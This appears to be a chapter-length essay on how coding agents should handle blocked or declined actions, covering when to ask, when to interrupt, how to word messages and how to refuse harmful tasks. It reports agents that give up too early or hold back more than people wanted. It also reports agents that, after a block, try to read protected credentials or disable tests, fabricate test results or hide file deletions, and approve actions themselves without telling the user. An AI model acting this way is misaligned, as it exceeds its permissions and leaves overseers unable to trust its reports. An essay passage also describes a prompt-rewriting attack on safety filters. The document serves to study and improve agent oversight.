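An agent can have every fact it needs and still lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how models handle this with 156 short scenarios on subjects such as files, calendars, purchases and code. In each one, a model sees an instruction and a proposed action, then chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The core of the test is 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. For example, the instruction in both scenarios might be to clean up generated files, while the proposed action is to move a file to the trash in one and to delete it permanently in the other.

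All ten models chose to act less often when the instruction no longer covered the proposed action, with drops of 78 to 100 percentage points. The drops were 17 to 63 points when the action became irreversible and 0 to 65 points when the stakes were higher. The last two results are less reliable because more than half of the pairs used to measure them also changed something else.

The models acted in 20 to 59 percent of the cases where a majority of three student annotators thought they should have held back. They held back in 19 to 29 percent of the cases where the majority thought they should have acted. The panel was small and its members often disagreed, but the models clearly made both kinds of mistake.

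The most worrying result was that every model asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Pochampally tested this by having the models carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for instance, asked in 47.5 percent of its judgements but in only 4.2 percent of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a model that gives sensible answers about when to ask may not ask when doing the work.

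### Recognising that a route is closed

With other blocks, the agent knows what the developer wants but not whether it can still make progress. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced twelve kinds of fault into the environments of otherwise solvable repair tasks and ran eight models on them. The right response depended on the fault. The agent should hand the problem over if it needed outside help, for example because it had no permission to edit the source files. It should finish part of the work if it could still make useful edits but not test them, and try again if a retry would clear the fault.

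When a fault needed outside help, the agents on average had enough evidence to recognise this after about seven or eight steps, but then made another 39 tool calls. In 34.0 percent of runs, they used up the 80-step budget. In 3.9 percent, the agent attempted something unsafe, such as trying to read protected credentials or disabling tests. Every unsafe attempt the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

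Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing a problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7 percent, and the share with unsafe attempts after the evidence was clear fell to 0.7 percent. The agents could already end a run honestly by marking the work as unverified, so the improvement came from having an explicit option to ask for help and being told to use it. The faults were technical, so the result may not fully apply to denials by a reviewer, but an agent that keeps trying after a denial is making a similar mistake.

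The tool also caused some agents to give up too early. In ten runs, an agent handed over a task without a repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent. An agent should therefore retry a call before asking for help if the fault may be temporary, but not if the call was deliberately denied.

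Providing a tool isn't enough for some models. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it, so the researchers added a monitor to the harness that pointed out the accumulated evidence and suggested reviewing the remaining work. On a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. When the researchers removed the fault after each accepted request, the agent solved 21.8 percent of these tasks, up from 7.6 percent. The monitor made almost no difference on tasks without a fault.

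### Asking more or asking less

The case for asking more often is that agents fail to ask many of the questions that matter. They ask less while working than when judging a proposed action, and they do much better once they have the missing information. Pochampally also describes a benchmark of 286 tasks in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs, and did so less often if they asked the user first. Some of these mistakes cause losses that are permanent or fall on other people, so even a fairly unlikely mistake can justify a ten-minute interruption.

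One argument for asking less is that many questions are unnecessary. More than half of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* were about things the user had already stated. Each needless question takes time and may make the developer less attentive to the next one, which would lower q for the questions that matter. People may also want fewer checks than models make. In *DelegationBench*, student annotators favoured acting in 8 of the 12 cases where the action went beyond the instruction, while the models almost always held back.

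These arguments are compatible because they mostly address different questions. An agent can ask more about irreversible or unauthorised steps and less about details it could look up or safely assume. A general instruction to ask more often doesn't reliably produce this pattern, as the Llama result shows. Specific rules seem more promising. When Pochampally gave three models written rules about when to act and when to ask, they chose correctly at least 97 percent of the time. The cases were short and artificial, but a developer could do the same by telling the agent at the start that it may delete local branches but must ask before changing remote ones.

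## Choosing the moment to interrupt

A question that takes one minute to answer can take much more of a developer's time, because they then have to find their place in the work they left. The time lost depends on when the question arrives, which a coding agent can often influence. It can ask before it starts, save the question for later, or work on something else until the developer is free.

### What an interruption costs a programmer

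Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 2005 activity logs from nearly 10,000 programming sessions by 85 people. A new session began whenever someone returned to the editor after a break of at least 15 minutes. Among sessions that included editing, the first edit came in less than a minute in only 10 percent, and after more than half an hour in about 30 percent. People usually had to look at other code first. In the sessions with detailed navigation data, they made an edit without visiting another method only 7.5 percent of the time.

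These times probably overstate how long an interruption delays a developer. Parnin and Rugaber acknowledge that the logs don't distinguish resuming an old task from thinking about a new one. A developer also forgets less during a quick reply to an agent than during a 15-minute break. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) cites several studies in which recovering from an interruption took 10 to 25 minutes. Ten minutes per question is therefore a reasonable guess for a developer who is concentrating on something else, but far too high for one who is watching the agent.

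Some moments are better than others for interrupting a busy person. Psychologists have found that people mentally divide an activity into units and largely agree on where the boundaries fall. Iqbal and Bailey call these boundaries breakpoints and distinguish three sizes. In programming, a fine breakpoint might be switching from editing code to compiling it, a medium one switching to another file in the same project, and a coarse one switching to something unrelated, such as a media player. In their controlled experiments, people resumed work faster and felt less frustrated when notifications waited for a breakpoint, and coarser breakpoints reduced the disruption further.

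The researchers had located those breakpoints in advance and sent the notifications by hand. Software has to detect breakpoints from what the user is doing, which is harder. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) report that their statistical models found breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling breakpoints of different sizes apart. Users still reacted faster and felt less frustrated when notifications came at breakpoints rather than immediately.

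An agent built into a code editor could use similar signals, for example by holding a minor question until the developer compiles the code or switches files. An agent in a terminal has less information about what the developer is doing, but it can detect when they have just sent it a message.

### Who should choose the moment

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested who or what should control the timing of interruptions. Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to save characters jumping from a building. Each trial lasted four and a half minutes and included 59 jumpers and 80 simple matching puzzles. The game kept running while a puzzle hid it.

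The puzzles arrived in four ways. With immediate interruption, each one appeared as soon as it was ready. With negotiated interruption, the screen flashed briefly and the player decided when to switch. With mediated interruption, the software tried to hold the puzzles back until few characters were falling. With scheduled interruption, it showed them every 25 seconds.

Players saved the most jumpers when they chose the moment themselves (negotiated interruption) and the fewest on the fixed schedule. In McFarlane's example, one player saved 80 of 118 jumpers without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. Players finished the puzzles soonest with immediate interruption, but made more mistakes on them. With negotiated interruption, they dealt with puzzles later and left more of them undone. McFarlane recommends negotiated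 interruption unless small delays are critical, in which case immediate interruption is better. Of the 36 participants, 17 liked the negotiated method best but five ranked it last, which is a reason to give developers a setting.

A permission prompt in a terminal works much like a negotiated interruption, because a developer in another window can leave it until later, but the agent sits idle until the developer responds. McFarlane's experiment supports using a quiet notice instead of a window that takes over the screen, though it also suggests that some quiet notices will go unanswered for a long time. The size of the benefit may not carry over to programming, since McFarlane's players couldn't pause the game and programmers can usually pause their work.

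### Checks during a long task

AI tools that take the initiative can also interrupt at a bad time. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) examine the trade-offs of tools that offer programming help unprompted. A developer can usually ignore such an offer, but a question about a declined action may hold up the rest of the task.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, people typically searched the agent's steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything after that point. Checking partway through takes some time but leaves fewer steps to search and redo. The researchers' model uses the probability that each step is correct and the time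 each activity needs, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, and has to redo every step from the first error onwards. Over n steps, the expected number of steps to redo is

n − (p + p² + … + pⁿ)

where the part in brackets is the expected number of correct steps before the first error. If p is 0.9 and the task has ten steps, the agent can expect to redo 4.1 of them. A check after step five splits the task into two stretches of five, each with 1.3 steps to redo, or 2.6 in total. The check therefore saves about 1.5 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that is 30 seconds, which is worthwhile if the developer is already watching and can check in ten seconds. It isn't worthwhile if the check pulls them away from other work for ten minutes. This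 version leaves out the search for the error and any mistakes in the second attempt, both of which the full model includes.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. Almost all of the benefit came from catching early errors, which saved about 29 percent. The checks saved about 2 percent when the error came in the middle of a task, and made the task 4.5 percent longer when it came late.

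The participants had no other work to return to, and six of their seven trials contained an error, so the test was probably a best case for extra checks. A developer with other work and a fairly reliable agent may need only a discussion before the agent starts, a question before any step that could do serious damage, and a review at the end. The researchers suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

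### The same warning at two different moments

Facebook's experience with Infer, a tool that looks for bugs in code without running it, supports raising problems during review (Distefano et al., *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, 2019). At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Android codebase and produced a list of issues. The team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but almost nobody did. The team then had Infer comment on each code change when its author submitted it for review. Developers fixed over 70 percent of the issues, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

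Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The first was that they had to drop their current work and recall other code to deal with an issue from the list, but during a review they already had the relevant code in mind. The second was that a comment on a new change usually concerned code they had just written, while an issue on the list might have nothing to do with their work or come from someone who had left the company.

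The switch changed both the timing and the relevance of the warnings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The nightly trial was also small. Still, the difference is large enough to justify putting a message about a declined action next to the change it affected. If the message appears only in a separate log, the developer has to find it and then work out which change it concerns.

### Handling a database migration

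Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to split the `full_name` column in an online shop's customer database into `given_name` and `family_name`. The agent is allowed to edit the code and the database, but the last step is deleting the old column, which destroys data. An automated reviewer could well deny that step.

The agent can foresee this, so it should raise the issue before it starts, while the developer is still thinking about the request. It could ask whether it may delete `full_name` once the copied data passes its checks. A clear yes may even prevent the denial. The agent can also look for other obstacles by reading the code and testing its login. It should leave out unlikely problems, or the developer will answer questions about things that never happen. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They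 found that some already set limits for their agents in advance, while others watch the work or review it afterwards.

While copying the data, the agent finds some names that don't divide neatly, such as single names and company names. If an interruption takes ten minutes and each answer takes another minute, five separate questions take 55 minutes, while one message containing all five takes 15. The agent should therefore set these names aside, copy the rest and ask about them together. It should ask separately for permission to delete the old column, because the developer might otherwise approve the deletion along with the trivial items. It should also ask right away any question whose answer could make its current work useless.

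After asking, the agent can continue with work that will be useful whatever the answer, such as writing tests for the new columns. It needs to know what a rejection covers, since a developer who says no to deleting the old column may still want the new ones. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach.

The agent must also avoid stopping at a point where the shop no longer works. If it replaced the old column in one step, every page that read `full_name` would break until the new code went live. A denial at that moment would leave the shop broken. A safer plan adds the new columns first and deletes the old one last:

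| Step | If the agent stops after this step |
|---|---|
| 1. Add the two new columns | The shop works as before |
| 2. Release code that writes to the old and new columns | The shop works, and new customers have both versions of their name |
| 3. Copy existing names in batches | The shop works, even between batches |
| 4. Release code that reads the new columns | The shop works, and the old column is still up to date |
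| 5. Make the old column optional and stop writing to it | The shop works, but the old column goes out of date |
| 6. Delete the old column | The shop works, but only a backup can restore the column |

This plan also shows how long each question can wait. The agent needs answers about the odd names before step 4, because code that reads only the new columns would show those customers without a name. It needs a decision about the deletion before step 5. Without one, it can stop after step 4 and leave a working shop with one unnecessary column, and the developer can decide the next day.

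Within a step, the agent may use a transaction, a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. If a denial interrupts a transaction, the agent should cancel the transaction before asking the developer, because an open transaction can lock data that other people need. Similarly, an agent that has renamed a function in half of the files that use it should finish or undo the renaming before it waits for an answer.

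The agent may still be blocked halfway through a change to a live system. It should then use permitted actions to restore the last working state. If it can't, it should interrupt the developer immediately, because delay does harm.

### When nobody is there to answer

In an unattended run, the developer can answer questions only before the work starts. Later messages have to wait, and the best place for them is usually the pull request, the page where people review proposed code changes. The reviewer is already thinking about the affected work, as Facebook's developers were when they saw Infer's comments.

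When the firewall of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent blocks a network request, a warning appears in the text of a new pull request or in a comment on an existing one, according to GitHub's documentation. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub (2025) described such warnings in July 2025, when it made it easier to add addresses to the list of permitted ones. These details often let a reviewer tell an ordinary software download from a suspicious connection. The agent has to explain in its own report how the block affected the result.

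The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover the setup steps that run before the agent starts or the separate servers that give the agent extra tools, so the absence of a warning doesn't mean the firewall checked every connection.

The message can also fail to arrive. GitHub (2026) reported a fault that lasted about 45 hours in June, during which the cloud agent could fail to report its progress, reply to comments or open pull requests. On average, about 8 percent of calls to the affected tools failed, with hourly peaks of around 26 percent. Many failed silently, so the jobs appeared to succeed. The harness should therefore log each declined action when it happens and check that the later message has reached the pull request. If a run produces no pull request, the message should go somewhere else visible, such as the task description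 that started the run.

Some messages can't wait for a review. Suppose the agent in the import example works overnight, declines to use the administrator's credential, and repairs the script using sample data. It can open a pull request and note there that the live connection is untested, and the developer can deal with it in the morning. But if other systems need the imported data by six o'clock, the harness should alert whoever is on call. Facebook already sends warnings about security issues in new code to the security engineer on call. The developer has to set the deadline and name the contact before the run starts, because the agent may have no way to find out who needs the data or when.

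## What the message should say

Developers may give even a well-timed message about a declined action only a few seconds of attention. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, and the answers could overlap. Nearly half (47.7 percent) said they read requests carefully, but 33.6 percent said they skim them, 31.8 percent said they check the named file, 25.2 percent said they focus on the command or title, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. These are self-reports, so the practitioners are probably less careful than they said. Developers may pay even less attention to a notice about a step the agent has already skipped, because the agent isn't waiting for an answer.

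The message has to make sense to someone who reads only a title and a file name. Within a few lines, that person needs to learn what the agent didn't do, who or what decided against it, what harm the action could have caused, where the work stands now and what they can do next.

### Microsoft's two checklists

Microsoft's product teams wanted to know when to interrupt people with a security warning and what to put in it. The company's usable security team first gave them 24 pages of guidance with 68 items, which busy engineers had no time to read. *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings* (Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, 2011) describes how this was cut to four words: a warning should be Necessary, Explained, Actionable and Tested (NEAT). A warning is necessary only if the software can't take a safe course on its own or put off the decision. It is actionable if the user can realistically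 work out the right answer, whether or not there is an attack.

The first test rules out some messages. If the agent replaces a blocked download with the same package from the official registry, the developer has nothing to decide, so a line in the final report is enough.

The team wrote a second checklist, SPRUCE, for the "Explained" part. To apply it to the broken import, suppose the database rejected the import's login because its password had expired, and the agent found the administrator's credential in `config/prod.env`.

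| Element | What the warning should contain | In the import example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The program that raised the question, and the item at issue | The coding agent, and the credential in `config/prod.env` |
| Process | Steps towards a good decision | Ask the database's owner what the credential is for |
| Risk | What could happen after a wrong decision | The agent could change or delete any table |
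| Unique knowledge | What the user knows and the software doesn't | Whether anyone meant the credential for repairs |
| Choices | The options, the result of each, and a recommendation | Renew the import's password (recommended), or approve the credential for one test |
| Evidence | Facts that bear on the decision | The import's password has expired |

Both checklists condense research and expert opinion. Reeder and his co-authors report that engineers remember the acronym, but give no measurements of the warnings engineers designed with it. They also had simpler decisions in mind, such as whether to run a downloaded program. A coding agent may have changed a dozen files before it was blocked, so its message also needs to describe the unfinished work, which SPRUCE doesn't cover.

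### What the agent did not do

The message should say what the declined action would have done, because the command alone often doesn't make that clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. In 31 reports, one cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. People choose which problems to report, so this figure doesn't measure how often prompts mislead people.

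In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for the result. Its only effect was to change one word on one line. In another example, the command was `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The first prompt was too long and the second too short, and neither showed which files would change.

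For the import, the agent should write that it did not log in to the production database as administrator, with the exact command below. The command is worth including because a quarter of the practitioners look at the command or title, and an expert may notice if the agent has described it wrongly. The message should also name `config/prod.env`, because almost a third look for the file.

A description of a declined action is partly a prediction, because the action never ran. Zhong and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork with YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The agent can run a doubtful command, see which files it changed and undo the damage. Agents corrected the problem themselves in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Nobody can undo the reading of a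 secret, so YoloFS prompts the user first, with a question that can be as short as "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" and contains little more than the operation and the file.

Staging works only for files, so it can't show what a command would do to a remote branch or a live database. In those cases, the agent has to rely on its own understanding and should say when it is guessing.

### Who or what decided

Four situations can leave the same piece of work undone, and each calls for a different next step from the developer. The table gives a wording for each, using the import as the example.

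| Situation | Wording | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot | "I can't log in as `import_user` because its password has expired." | Repair the fault |
| Not permitted | "The automated reviewer blocked the administrator login." | Approve that exact action if the tool allows it, or change the rule |
| Chose not to | "I chose not to use the administrator credential because you hadn't approved it." | Give permission or more information |
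| The check timed out | "The safety check timed out, so I haven't logged in. The reviewer did not judge the login unsafe." | Wait for a retry, or review the action by hand |

The message should say whether the agent chose not to act or was blocked, because confusing the two can waste the developer's time. If the agent writes "I can't" when it chose not to, the developer may look for a fault that doesn't exist. If it writes "I chose not to" when it was blocked, the developer may try to persuade the agent, even though it can't lift the block.

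When the agent can't tell from a bare error what caused it, the harness should pass on the cause if it has it. Otherwise the agent should report the error and say that it doesn't know the cause, since a confident guess could send the developer to the wrong settings page.

Developers can also be wrong about who approved an action. Michael and Roesner found that when a tool was set to "Needs approval", Claude's chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. For example, it created an email draft and, when asked why, replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. Someone who believes they approve every action will assume nothing happened if they weren't asked. An agent that sometimes decides for the user should therefore label its approvals as clearly as its denials.

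These wordings suit practical reasons for declining, such as a missing approval; a moral objection also raises questions of tone. No experiment described here compared the four wordings, so the argument for keeping them separate is that the reasons for declining have different remedies.

### What could have gone wrong

Explaining a risk in a few words is harder than it looks. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a new version of the warning that Chrome shows when it can't confirm that a connection to a website is private. The new version replaced text about certificates and the computer's operating system with a warning that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, "for example, passwords, messages, or credit cards". It required about a sixth-grade reading level, compared with eleventh grade for the old version.

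The researchers tested the warning texts of four browsers and their own with 7,537 survey responses. In one question, they asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on the computer or have the email read by a hacker. The second answer is correct. With the old Chrome text, 37.7 percent chose it, and with the new text, 49.2 percent did, which is about what random guessing would produce.

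People understood the extent of the danger even less well. With either Chrome text, only 18 percent picked bank statements when asked what a hacker might see if they ignored a warning on a bank's website. With the new text, 65 percent chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Felt and colleagues think the advice they followed was partly contradictory, because it is hard to be specific in a text that is also brief, simple and free of technical terms. They chose brevity, and acknowledge that a longer or more technical text might have worked better.

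A message to developers can use precise technical terms and still be easy to understand, because developers already know many of them. "This could pose a security risk" is simple but leaves out the extent of the risk. "This login can change every table in the production database" is almost as short, and a developer knows what it means. The agent should still avoid terms the developer may not know, such as those from cryptography or the reviewer's internal categories.

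The message also shouldn't make the danger sound more certain than it is. A reviewer's denial may well be a false alarm, and the agent may have received only the name of a rule. In that case, the agent should pass on the name and say that the reviewer gave no further reason. If the agent invents a plausible explanation, the developer will probably take it for the reviewer's own.

### Where the work stands

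The developer also needs to know what the agent changed before it stopped, what it tested, and whether anything is now broken or about to break. The agent's own account of this can be wrong. In the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the damage, Zhong and colleagues found that 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had happened and 11 percent gave a false account, such as made-up test results. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. These rates don't apply to ordinary runs, because a collection of damage reports is unlikely to include agents that noticed a mistake in time, but they do show that a fluent summary is weak evidence of what the agent did.

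Wherever possible, the facts should come from the harness, which can list the changed files, the commands that ran and their results. The agent can add what the list leaves out, for example that the repaired script has only run on sample data. Many developers would welcome such a record. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6 percent of the 115 respondents had doubts about whether agents do what they claim, and 57.9 percent of those who answered the permission questions wanted persistent information or logs.

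The message should also cover what the agent did after the block. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Codex could have answered this in one sentence, such as "I used the sample file instead and did not connect to the database."

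### What the developer can choose

The way a warning presents the options can influence people far more than its text does. Felt and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on Chrome users, with over 4,000 warnings in each group. Users heeded 30.9 percent of the old warnings, 32.1 percent of those with new text in the old layout, and 58.3 percent of those with both the new text and a new layout. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing to the site behind the word "Advanced". After Chrome adopted the design for everyone, the rate rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent months later.

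About half of the survey respondents were confused about the threat after reading the same text, so many of those who turned back probably didn't know what they were avoiding. If a coding tool highlights one option, some developers are likely to choose it without understanding the question, so the highlighted option should do little harm when chosen without thought.

Chrome could always treat turning back as the safe choice, but always recommending rejection would not suit a coding agent, because many denials may be false alarms and a rejected step can leave something important broken. In the import example, the agent should recommend renewing the import's own password. Renewing it gives the agent no access that the import didn't already have, and the nightly job needs the password renewed anyway. If the agent has no good reason to prefer an option, it should say so and ask for the missing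 fact, such as whether the administrator's credential is meant for repairs.

Each option also needs a description of what it will do. An earlier version of Microsoft's checklist, which Reeder and colleagues called CHARGE US, listed this description separately from the options themselves, but many prompts still omit it. The Codex prompt for replacing a word offered the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". `sed -i` edits files in place, so a developer who chooses that answer to approve one small change may also be approving later edits to other files. "Allow this edit to `foo` only" and "Allow all future `sed -i` edits" would make the difference clear.

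There is good evidence that programmers act on a warning that tells them what to do instead. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues added warnings to PyCrypto, a Python encryption library. When a programmer's code ran but used an insecure method, the output included a message with seven parts: a warning sign, the cause, the file and line, the possible consequences, secure code to use instead, instructions for switching the warning off, and links to further reading. The researchers randomly assigned 53 Python developers to the ordinary or modified library and gave them two short tasks.

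With the warning, developers fixed 8 of 11 insecure solutions (73 percent). Without it, they fixed 1 of the 22 solutions that would have triggered the warning. Three of the eight repairs used the suggested code unchanged. In the other five, developers chose a different secure setting, although two of them seemed to have had trouble getting the suggested code to run. A suggestion can evidently help even if the developer doesn't follow it exactly.

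The result has limits. The researchers sent over 38,000 invitations, and the few people who took part were probably more motivated than most programmers. They were seeing the warning for the first time, in a short exercise. The warning was always correct, whereas a denied action is often harmless. Since everyone in the warning group saw all seven parts, the experiment can't show which parts produced the result.

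Developers have mixed feelings about two parts of the message, the suggested alternative and the instructions for switching the warning off. In *Listen to Developers!* (Gorski, Acar and colleagues, 2020), 25 professional developers discussed the PyCrypto warning in focus groups. Twelve were neutral about or opposed to suggesting an alternative in the warning, mainly because a library has no information about why someone chose an old encryption method. A coding agent has more to go on, with the task description and the surrounding code, but these may not show why a credential is in a file. The developers also wanted to be able to switch the warning off, but some thought the instructions belonged in the documentation, because people would copy them from the warning without thinking. People might also choose "always allow" without thinking, so a coding tool should make it less prominent than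 "allow once".

### How much to explain

Most of the developers who saw the warning from the 2018 experiment in 2020 found it far too long, although it had worked in the experiment. When the focus groups drew their own versions, 23 people produced short messages with a clear title. Most of these messages also had colour, a link to more information, a label such as "WARNING" and the location of the code. The developers accepted more detail in a code editor or a build report, where it doesn't crowd out other output.

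The experiment measured whether people fixed their code after seeing a long warning once. The focus groups recorded what 25 men, recruited around Cologne, said they would like to see every day, and nobody tested whether their shorter designs would lead to safer code. Together, the two studies suggest keeping most of the long warning's content but showing only part of it at first.

A sensible default is a one- or two-line message that gives the effect on the task and the most important decision. The exact command, the error message and the agent's reasoning can go behind a link or a key press. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1 percent of practitioners sometimes skip or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

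Which facts come first matters more than how long the message is. A short message can hide important facts. Chrome's brief text failed to convey what was at risk, and Felt and colleagues did not expect many people to open the technical explanation behind "Advanced". Designers should assume that most people will miss a fact that appears only in the details. A long message can also hide the point, as the word-replacement prompt shows.

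If a developer who reads only the first two lines might make a harmful choice that reading the rest would prevent, the fact that would prevent it should move into the visible part. For example, the expired password belongs at the top of the import message because it will also stop the next nightly run. The network port that the agent checked can stay in the details.

By the same test, the message should be longer when an action is irreversible or unfamiliar. Before deleting the `full_name` column in the database migration, the agent should state that only a backup can restore the data, when the latest backup ran and whether anyone has tested restoring from it. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how. For an unfamiliar command, one sentence on what it does is often enough.

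Developers seem willing to read more in such cases. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said the same about unexpected requests. A longer message may also attract attention if most are short. One focus-group developer first thought the PyCrypto warning had too much text, then concluded that so much text must mean something bad. Length would stop attracting attention if every message were long, and even short messages lose their effect when they come too often.

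Browser research is therefore a useful but partial guide to writing for developers. It shows that people decide quickly and that layout can influence their decisions, and the 73 percent repair rate in the PyCrypto experiment was similar to the share of browser warnings that people heeded in some earlier studies. The advice about content is less applicable. Gorski and colleagues concluded from the focus groups that only two of six design goals for warnings to the general public apply directly to warnings from a programming library: be concise and accurate, and follow a consistent layout. Developers understand more technical language than the public, can often repair the cause of a warning, and sometimes have good reasons to go ahead anyway.

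### Three versions of the import message

Suppose the agent has found that a supplier changed the date format in its file. The agent has corrected the import script and tested it on a sample. It couldn't test the script on the live database because the password for `import_user`, the import's own login, has expired. It noticed the administrator's credential but did not use it. The next import is due at 02:00.

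The first version is too terse:

> Import script updated. Database access denied.

Neither sentence is much use to the developer. "Denied" suggests that a rule or a reviewer blocked the agent, but the password had expired and the agent had declined to use another login. The developer can't tell whether anyone has tested the script or whether they need to do anything. Someone who skims the message may take the first sentence as good news and do nothing, and the import will fail again at 02:00.

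The second version is too long:

> Last night's logs and `import_orders.py` show that the supplier changed the date format in its file. I updated the date parser and added four tests, which all pass on a sample file. I couldn't confirm the fix on the production database because the server returned an authentication error. The host name, port and network connection are correct, but the password for `import_user` seems to have expired, which may also affect future runs. I found an administrator credential in `config/prod.env` that might allow a connection. I didn't use it because it was beyond the scope of this task and could have led to unauthorised access, accidental data loss or compliance problems. How would you like to continue?

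The message is accurate and contains almost all the facts the developer needs. But it follows the order in which the agent worked, so the most urgent fact comes near the end, in the vague phrase "may affect future runs". The list of risks would fit any credential and leaves out what this one can do. The closing request leaves the developer to work out the options.

A good version could look like this:

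> Tonight's 02:00 import will fail unless you renew the password for `import_user`. I fixed the date error in `import_orders.py`, but I couldn't test it on the live database because that password has expired.
>
> I found an administrator credential in `config/prod.env` and chose not to use it. It can change every table, and you hadn't approved it for this task. I have made no changes to the database.
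>
> 1. Renew the password (recommended). I can then run the live test, and tonight's import can log in.
> 2. Let me use the administrator credential for one test. This would check the repair, but tonight's import would still fail.
>
> Details: error message, changed files, sample test results

The first paragraph would be enough for a notification. It begins with the consequence that has a deadline and names the file the agent changed. The second paragraph is needed because the credential is powerful and the developer may not know it is in the file. "Couldn't" refers to the expired password and "chose not to" refers to the agent's own decision, so the developer knows there is a fault to repair and no rule to change. The recommended option is safe even for someone who picks it without reading the rest.

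The message still needs testing, as Microsoft's checklist requires. A team could show it to developers for ten seconds, then ask whether tonight's import will run, whether the agent has changed the database, and what would happen under the second option. The team would need to check these answers as well as count how many people choose the recommended option, because Chrome's new layout nearly doubled the share of warnings people heeded while most of them still misjudged what was at risk.

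## Refusing a task because it could do harm

Sometimes the model or the provider's safety filter blocks a task because of the harm people could do with the finished work. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent for a program that encrypts every file on a machine and deletes the backups. Ransomware works this way, and the reason for refusing would remain even if the developer owned the machine and had approved every command.

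A missing permission blocks only one way of reaching an acceptable goal. In the import example, the agent could ask for a login with fewer rights and still finish the repair. When the goal itself is harmful, a different method doesn't help. For example, writing ransomware in another programming language doesn't make it safer. The agent should instead look for harmless work that meets the developer's legitimate need, if there is one.

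The developer's approval also matters less when a task could do harm. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a paper on machines that deliberately disobey commands, assumes that the user can override a machine's objection. This works when the agent declines because it lacks permission, since the developer is usually responsible for the systems at stake. But malware harms other people, and the developer can't consent for them. The model also can't reliably check a claim such as "this is my own server". More context may change the model's judgement, but it won't necessarily change whether the provider's rules allow the task. OpenAI warns users that rewording a request does not change whether its policies allow it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, even for customers whose identity the company has checked.

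Explaining a refusal can help an attacker, who can change the detail that triggered it and try again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's filters, mentions an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on whether the filter flagged the last version. Withholding the reason would not stop this attack, which needs only a yes or no, but a detailed reason would probably speed it up. A reasonable compromise is to give the general category of concern and a way to appeal, but not the exact trigger.

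### Three ways to refuse

Suppose a security engineer learns of a newly published flaw in an image library. The engineer asks an agent to find out whether the flaw affects the company's upload service, fix it, and write a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) as proof. If the model objects to writing the exploit, it could respond in three ways:

| Approach | Message |
|---|---|
| Refuse briefly | "I can't help with that request." |
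| Refuse with a reason | "I won't write a working exploit, because the same code could break into any server that still has this flaw." |
| Do the safe part and state what is missing | "The upload service used an affected version of the library. I updated it, and the existing tests pass. I didn't write a working exploit, because the same code could break into any server that still has this flaw. I therefore haven't tested whether an attacker could have reached the flaw in your service." |

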